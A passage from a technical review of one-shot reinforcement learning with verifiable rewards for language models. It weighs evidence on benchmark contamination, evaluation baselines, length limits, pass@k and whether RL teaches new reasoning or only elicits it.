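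Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH500, 42.2% of their AMC problems and 20.0% of AIME 2024. It often gave the correct answer too, despite seeing only part of the question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% of MATH500 and none of the AMC or AIME 2024 problems. Qwen completed none of the problems from AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's release, and only one of the 272 in Minerva Math.

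They then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Performance improved steadily when they rewarded accurate answers and collapsed when they rewarded inaccurate ones. Random rewards gave unstable gains that were marginal at best. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards work on MATH500 by bringing out memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

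The recall test is strong evidence of contamination, but the training experiment is weaker evidence that contamination causes the gains. Long arithmetic problems differ from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new, and a model may have fewer useful habits for random rewards to strengthen on them. The clipping and memory explanations can also both be true, since a model is already likely to write an answer it has memorized. Contamination doesn't have to be verbatim, either. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, argued in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen had probably trained on near-copies of test questions with different numbers.

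Memorization of the training problems is a lesser concern, because recalling the answer to one problem would not explain better scores on hundreds of others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that none of DeepScaleR's sources appear in the listed training data for Qwen2.5-Math, but that is weak reassurance given how many AMC problems the model can complete.

In their slides, Wang and colleagues accept that contamination exists but say it does not overturn the one-shot result. Readers can check this claim directly against their figures for the two tests that Qwen had hardly memorized.

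| Model and test | Base model | Format reward | Wind problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Minerva Math | 8.1 | 17.6 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| 7B, Minerva Math | 11.0 | 24.3 | 27.9 | 33.8 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 14.6 |

In all four rows, training on the wind problem beats the format reward, so memory is unlikely to account for the whole of the further gain. The result for the smaller model on Minerva Math is the most convincing, with a difference of 12.2 points, or about 33 problems. The AIME differences amount to roughly one problem or less. But the full pool also beats the wind problem in every row, and on the 7-billion-weight model one problem gives only about half of the pool's gain beyond format, or less. Wang and colleagues are probably right that one-shot RLVR works on unfamiliar problems. The claim that it matches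 the full pool holds up less well there. (π13 does better than the pool on AIME 2025 for the small model, at 10.8, but much worse on Minerva Math, at 23.5.)

### Weak baselines and short answer limits

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven papers, including the one-shot paper. They argue that most of the seven understate how well the models did before training. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could reproduce many of the gains without changing the model.

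*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarizes two objections to the one-shot paper. The first is that it used an unsuitable sampling temperature, such as 0.1, and the second is that its evaluation procedures differed before and after training. The 0.1 example is wrong, because Wang and colleagues used 0 and 0.6. They also describe a single evaluation procedure for each model, apart from the small difference in numerical precision noted earlier.

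The general criticism is more convincing. Chandak and colleagues report a score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 before training, compared with 51.0% in the one-shot paper. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template (the standard text placed around each question) sharply lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from RLVR only recovers this loss. The higher baseline is close to the 65.8% that Wang and colleagues obtained with the format reward, so the critique and the control imply a similar correction. One-shot RLVR reached 79.2% on that test, which is still a substantial gain over the higher baseline. A fair comparison would also use the better evaluation for the trained model, which might raise its score too.

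Wang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from a stronger one to write long solutions. They trained it with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, then tested it with limits of about 8,000 and about 32,000.

| Training set | Average, 8k limit | Average, 32k limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 44.9 |
| Wind problem | 42.3 | 46.3 |
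| 16 problems | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| 1,209 problems | 47.4 | 48.6 |

When the output limit is long enough for the model to finish its answers, the gain from training on the wind problem shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.4, and the gain from training on the full pool shrinks from 9.5 to 3.7. The longer limit alone adds 7.0 points to the untrained model's score, more than one-shot training adds at either limit. The main result does not hold for this model, since training on one problem gives less than half of the full pool's gain at both limits.

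*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) finds the same effect in ordinary RLVR. It compares 20 released models with the models they started from, including the distilled DeepSeek model, on mathematics and physics problems. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished within the limit. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68%, while the starting models scored 44% under a short limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens.

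Training still helped when the starting model had enough room to finish its answers. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the length limit used in training. All 16 trained models were correct more often than their starting models on the physics problems that both finished, and in 12 cases the improvement was too large to attribute to chance.

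Few studies of very small training sets separate these effects. *Beyond Variance* (2026), for example, trains on one easy and one hard problem and rewards only correct answers, so its runs cannot show how much a format reward would have achieved.

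## Whether the result shows that reinforcement learning only elicits

Wang and colleagues see the one-shot result as strong evidence that base models can already reason well and that training only brings this ability out. They argue that a single problem adds almost no knowledge, yet training on it improves a model about as much as training on 1,209 problems.

The claim about knowledge is sound, since the base model could already do nearly all of the wind problem. But the model learns from its own graded answers as well as from the problem. By step 1,540, when its average score peaked, it had written about 1.6 million answers (1,024 per step). Even late in training, it still made occasional mistakes for GRPO to correct.

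Right-or-wrong grades on a sail problem can't teach the model a theorem it has never seen, but they can reinforce habits, such as checking a calculation, that help with other problems. So the model is very unlikely to have learned new facts from such a small training set, though it could still have learned a skill through practice.

Practice on one problem is also more varied than it might seem. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) measures how many distinct states a model reaches in training, where a state is roughly a situation in which the model has to choose its next token. The model's own answers to one query covered 71.5% of the states, and its answers to 16 queries covered 98.9%. The feedback in that study came from a teacher model and was much more informative than a right-or-wrong grade.

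### A match between small training runs

Training on one problem matched training on 1,209 for small models specialized in mathematics, in runs of 2,000 steps, which shows that the other 1,208 problems added little in those runs. The result doesn't rule out larger gains from a longer run on more or harder problems, and Wang and colleagues deny that their work makes larger datasets useless.

One comparison in their paper supports their view. DeepScaleR's developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on all of their roughly 40,000 problems, raising the limit on answer length in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 24,000. With a 32,000-token limit at test time, this raised the six-benchmark average by 7.4 points, compared with 3.7 for the pool of 1,209 and 1.4 for the wind problem. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 29.8 to 41.4, while training on the wind problem raised it only to 31.0. The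 larger run had longer answers as well as more data, so the data may not account for all of the additional gain.

A more direct test is to give the base model extra attempts and see whether it already solves the problems that the trained model solves. Wang and colleagues did this with eight attempts at each of 100 problems, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

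| Model | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Base model | 43 |
| Format reward, best version | 46 |
| One-shot RLVR, best version (step 980) | 55 |
| One-shot RLVR, step 1,500 | 50 |
| Full pool, best version (step 160) | 54 |
| Full pool, step 1,500 | 44 |

The base model solves 43 problems when given eight attempts at each, and the model trained on the wind problem solves about 27 with one attempt. This is consistent with training only eliciting abilities the base model already had. But the best one-shot model, also given eight attempts, solves 12 more problems than the base model. The base model might solve those 12 too if given more attempts, but Wang and colleagues don't report results for more than eight.

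### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues did test large numbers of attempts, up to 1,024 per problem, but on models trained with ordinary RLVR rather than one-shot RLVR. They compared these models with their base models, using the same prompts for both. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two coding models and a model that answers mathematics questions about images, comparing each with the instruction-tuned or distilled model it started from.

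The trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tracked the change during a single run, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and testing it on 821 others.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
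| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. On MATH500, however, the model at step 150 still had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (97.2 compared with 96.2).

Later work finds the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that every RLVR method tested on Qwen2.5-3B left the model with fewer distinct approaches to problems than the base model.

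*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss to continued training on problems that the model has nearly solved, but the pass@8 results above don't fit this explanation well. Under it, one-shot RLVR should be especially harmful, because it spends most of its run on a problem the model has mastered. The counts are small, but the one-shot model solved five fewer problems at step 1,500 than at its best, while the model trained on the full pool solved ten fewer.

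Yue and colleagues then looked for signs that the trained models' solutions were new. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. For two AIME problems, they had the base and trained models write 16 answers each. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about as low as on its own more typical answers, so they conclude that the base model could easily have written the trained model's answers.

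Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is a poor test for rare but important choices because it averages over all tokens. If 40 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are each ten times less likely than the base model's usual choices, the whole answer becomes 10⁴⁰ times less likely, but its perplexity rises by only about 10%.

Correct answers can also come from bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

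These judgments were fairly lenient. One of the base model's AIME solutions that they print as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Its method is valid and the two mistakes cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73.

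By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, scored clearly above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. So pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current" RLVR, and suggest that better exploration, more training or multi-turn interaction with an environment might change the result.

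Yue and colleagues show that base models can often produce the solutions that trained models give. Wang and colleagues complement this by showing that training on very little data can make a model give those solutions more often. Neither paper shows that the base model could have solved the 12 extra problems in the pass@8 test.

### Counting only sound reasoning

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. Random guessing would get about 64% of AIME problems right within 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and had an 8-billion-weight model check each solution several times.

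On ordinary pass@k, they too found that the base model caught up with the trained model. When they counted only sound solutions, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It must have found sound solutions to some problems for which the base model found none in 1,024 attempts, which would count as teaching when each model is allowed that many attempts. The difference was less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva Math.

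The result depends on a fairly small judge model, which may mark the base model down for untidy writing as well as for errors. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's hardest decisions by hand, and the trained model still scored highly when a solution counted only if every check found it sound. Lucky guesses can't explain the crossings that Yue and colleagues found in coding, because a program must pass a set of tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite another 2025 study, AceReason-Nemotron, in which the trained model kept its lead on a coding benchmark.

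They also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the rewarded answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. Training favours sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. But if p is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce, so the theorem is compatible with elicitation.

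The wind problem fits this theory badly. The more accurate answer gets no reward, and late in training the model gets full reward for gibberish that ends in 12.8. The model's test answers improve at that stage even though the reward doesn't reliably separate good reasoning from bad.

Longer training might also teach more. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found new reasoning patterns after prolonged RLVR, but also some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped too early.

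Most of this research also stops at 32 billion parameters because RLVR is expensive, as Wen and colleagues note. Results at this scale may not carry over to the much larger training runs at leading laboratories. DeepSeek noticed the pass@k pattern in 2024 while developing GRPO, but only on one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks.

### Learning to combine skills

A model could also learn something new by combining things it can already do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning teaches new skills this way. In their controlled experiments, a model that had learned to combine skills on one task could also combine skills on a second task without having practised combinations there, as long as it already knew the second task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

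Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and used expressions with structures they had not seen in training.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. On test questions that joined three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on the pairs, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

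Training on separate skills is much less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored over 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five problems in finite-field arithmetic. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it did not help at all, even though the model knew the individual skills. The paper notes that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

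In these experiments, reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills, but in some settings the model needs something to start from. One-shot RLVR may also benefit from practice in combining skills, which would help explain why training on the whole wind problem worked better than training on only the cube root calculation in it.

### Problems the model never solves

RLVR in general can't learn from a problem that the model never solves, because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems most likely to require new reasoning therefore provide no signal.

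One-shot RLVR makes 1,024 attempts at its training problem in every step instead of eight, which gives a hard problem an unusually good chance of being solved. It still failed on π1208, a probability problem with the answer 961/1280.

Cai and colleagues got around this limit by using solutions from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem, then chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it had not solved. They trained the model on the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran ordinary GRPO on a wider set. They repeated the process three times, choosing new problems each time.

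Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The models could solve more problems than before, but the teacher's solutions gave them a starting point they had lacked, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have done this alone. It does suggest that a few dozen well-chosen solutions can be enough to make such gains possible.

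### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in the answers the gain comes from. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, they compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of it trained with GRPO. As the base model wrote each answer, they checked whether both models preferred the same next token. If not, they inserted the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model continued as usual.

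| Method | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same start, with the base model's top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7 | 51% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

The two models differed at only about 4% of positions. Starting with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, was enough to produce about a third of the gain.

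Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it was enough to make the base model favour its more likely answers more strongly. They sampled answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. On MATH500, this recovered about 18% of the gain from training. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the method did no better overall than always taking the base model's most likely next token.

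So RLVR does more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely. This is still consistent with elicitation, since training can also favour correct answers that have a low probability under the base model. But those answers can be hard to elicit. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the trained model's pauses to check its work by forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points chosen by a simple rule, and the base model's score fell to 4.5%.

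The results don't fit the idea that training adds a separate body of new mathematics either. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the combined answers, and most of the changes in a sample of successful answers were to ordinary wording. The other 4% is still a lot of help, at about 250 tokens in an average answer of 6,217. Each of those tokens also affects what the base model writes next, so a small change can redirect the whole solution.

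At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The trained model's pass@k therefore understates the value of what it learned. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that training created solutions the base model could never reach.

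RLVR plausibly improves many small choices, which together make long solutions far more likely. The base model can carry out nearly all the steps, but it rarely makes enough good choices in a row. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on thousands of problems, so repeating their experiment with a one-shot model would show whether training on a single problem improves the same choices.
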